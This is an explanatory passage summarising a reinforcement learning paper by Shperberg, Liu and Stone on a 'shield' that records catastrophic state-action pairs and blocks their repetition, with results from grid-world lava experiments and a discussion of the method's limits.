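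Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, accept that the first accident of each kind will happen and try to prevent repeats. Their supervisor uses a table of catastrophic state-action pairs and makes no predictions. The table starts empty. Whenever an action turns out to be catastrophic, the supervisor adds the pair and from then on blocks that action in that state.

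If the entries are correct, the table never blocks a safe action and never allows the same mistake twice. Several agents can also share a table, so that after one warehouse robot in a fleet of 100 slips on a patch of polish, the other 99 are kept from doing the same. If the robots had separate tables, each could slip there once.

Shperberg and colleagues assume that there are a limited number of distinct states, that the table fits in memory, and that something tells the agent which action was catastrophic. The third assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because the action just before an accident may not have caused it, as with the robot that brakes too late. They suggest running a simulator backwards to find the action after which the accident became unavoidable, or asking experts to investigate, as they do after air accidents.

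The method was tested on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal. About 94 per cent of episodes had no lava. In the rest, lava covered one or more cells, in any of about 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements. The agent could not see the lava and received only a code for the arrangement, so it could not apply what it had learned about one arrangement to another. It gained 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava.

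The researchers added the table to PPO, a common learning method, and compared it with ordinary PPO and several methods designed for safety. Over five runs, the version with the table never repeated a mistake and was the only one that reliably learned the best route. Every other method repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes. Two very cautious agents made fewer mistakes overall only because they hardly moved.

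Ten agents with a shared table learned the best route about ten times as fast as ten agents with separate tables, and made fewer mistakes as a group. In another test, the goal could be in any of three corners. The agent with the table learned to reach all three after about 30,000 steps on average, while agents trained with all the other methods stayed where they were. The table was equally useful for all three goals because lava is dangerous wherever the goal is.

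The grid suited the method because the agent could encounter the same situation many times. A real robot almost never returns to the same position, speed and lighting, so a table that needs exact matches would rarely find one. A classifier trained on the table's entries could recognise similar situations, and after one accident it might keep the robot away from polish in other parts of the warehouse. But it could block safe actions and even let the robot repeat an old mistake. Shperberg and colleagues suggest using a table for mistakes that have already happened and a classifier for similar ones, but they did not test this combination.
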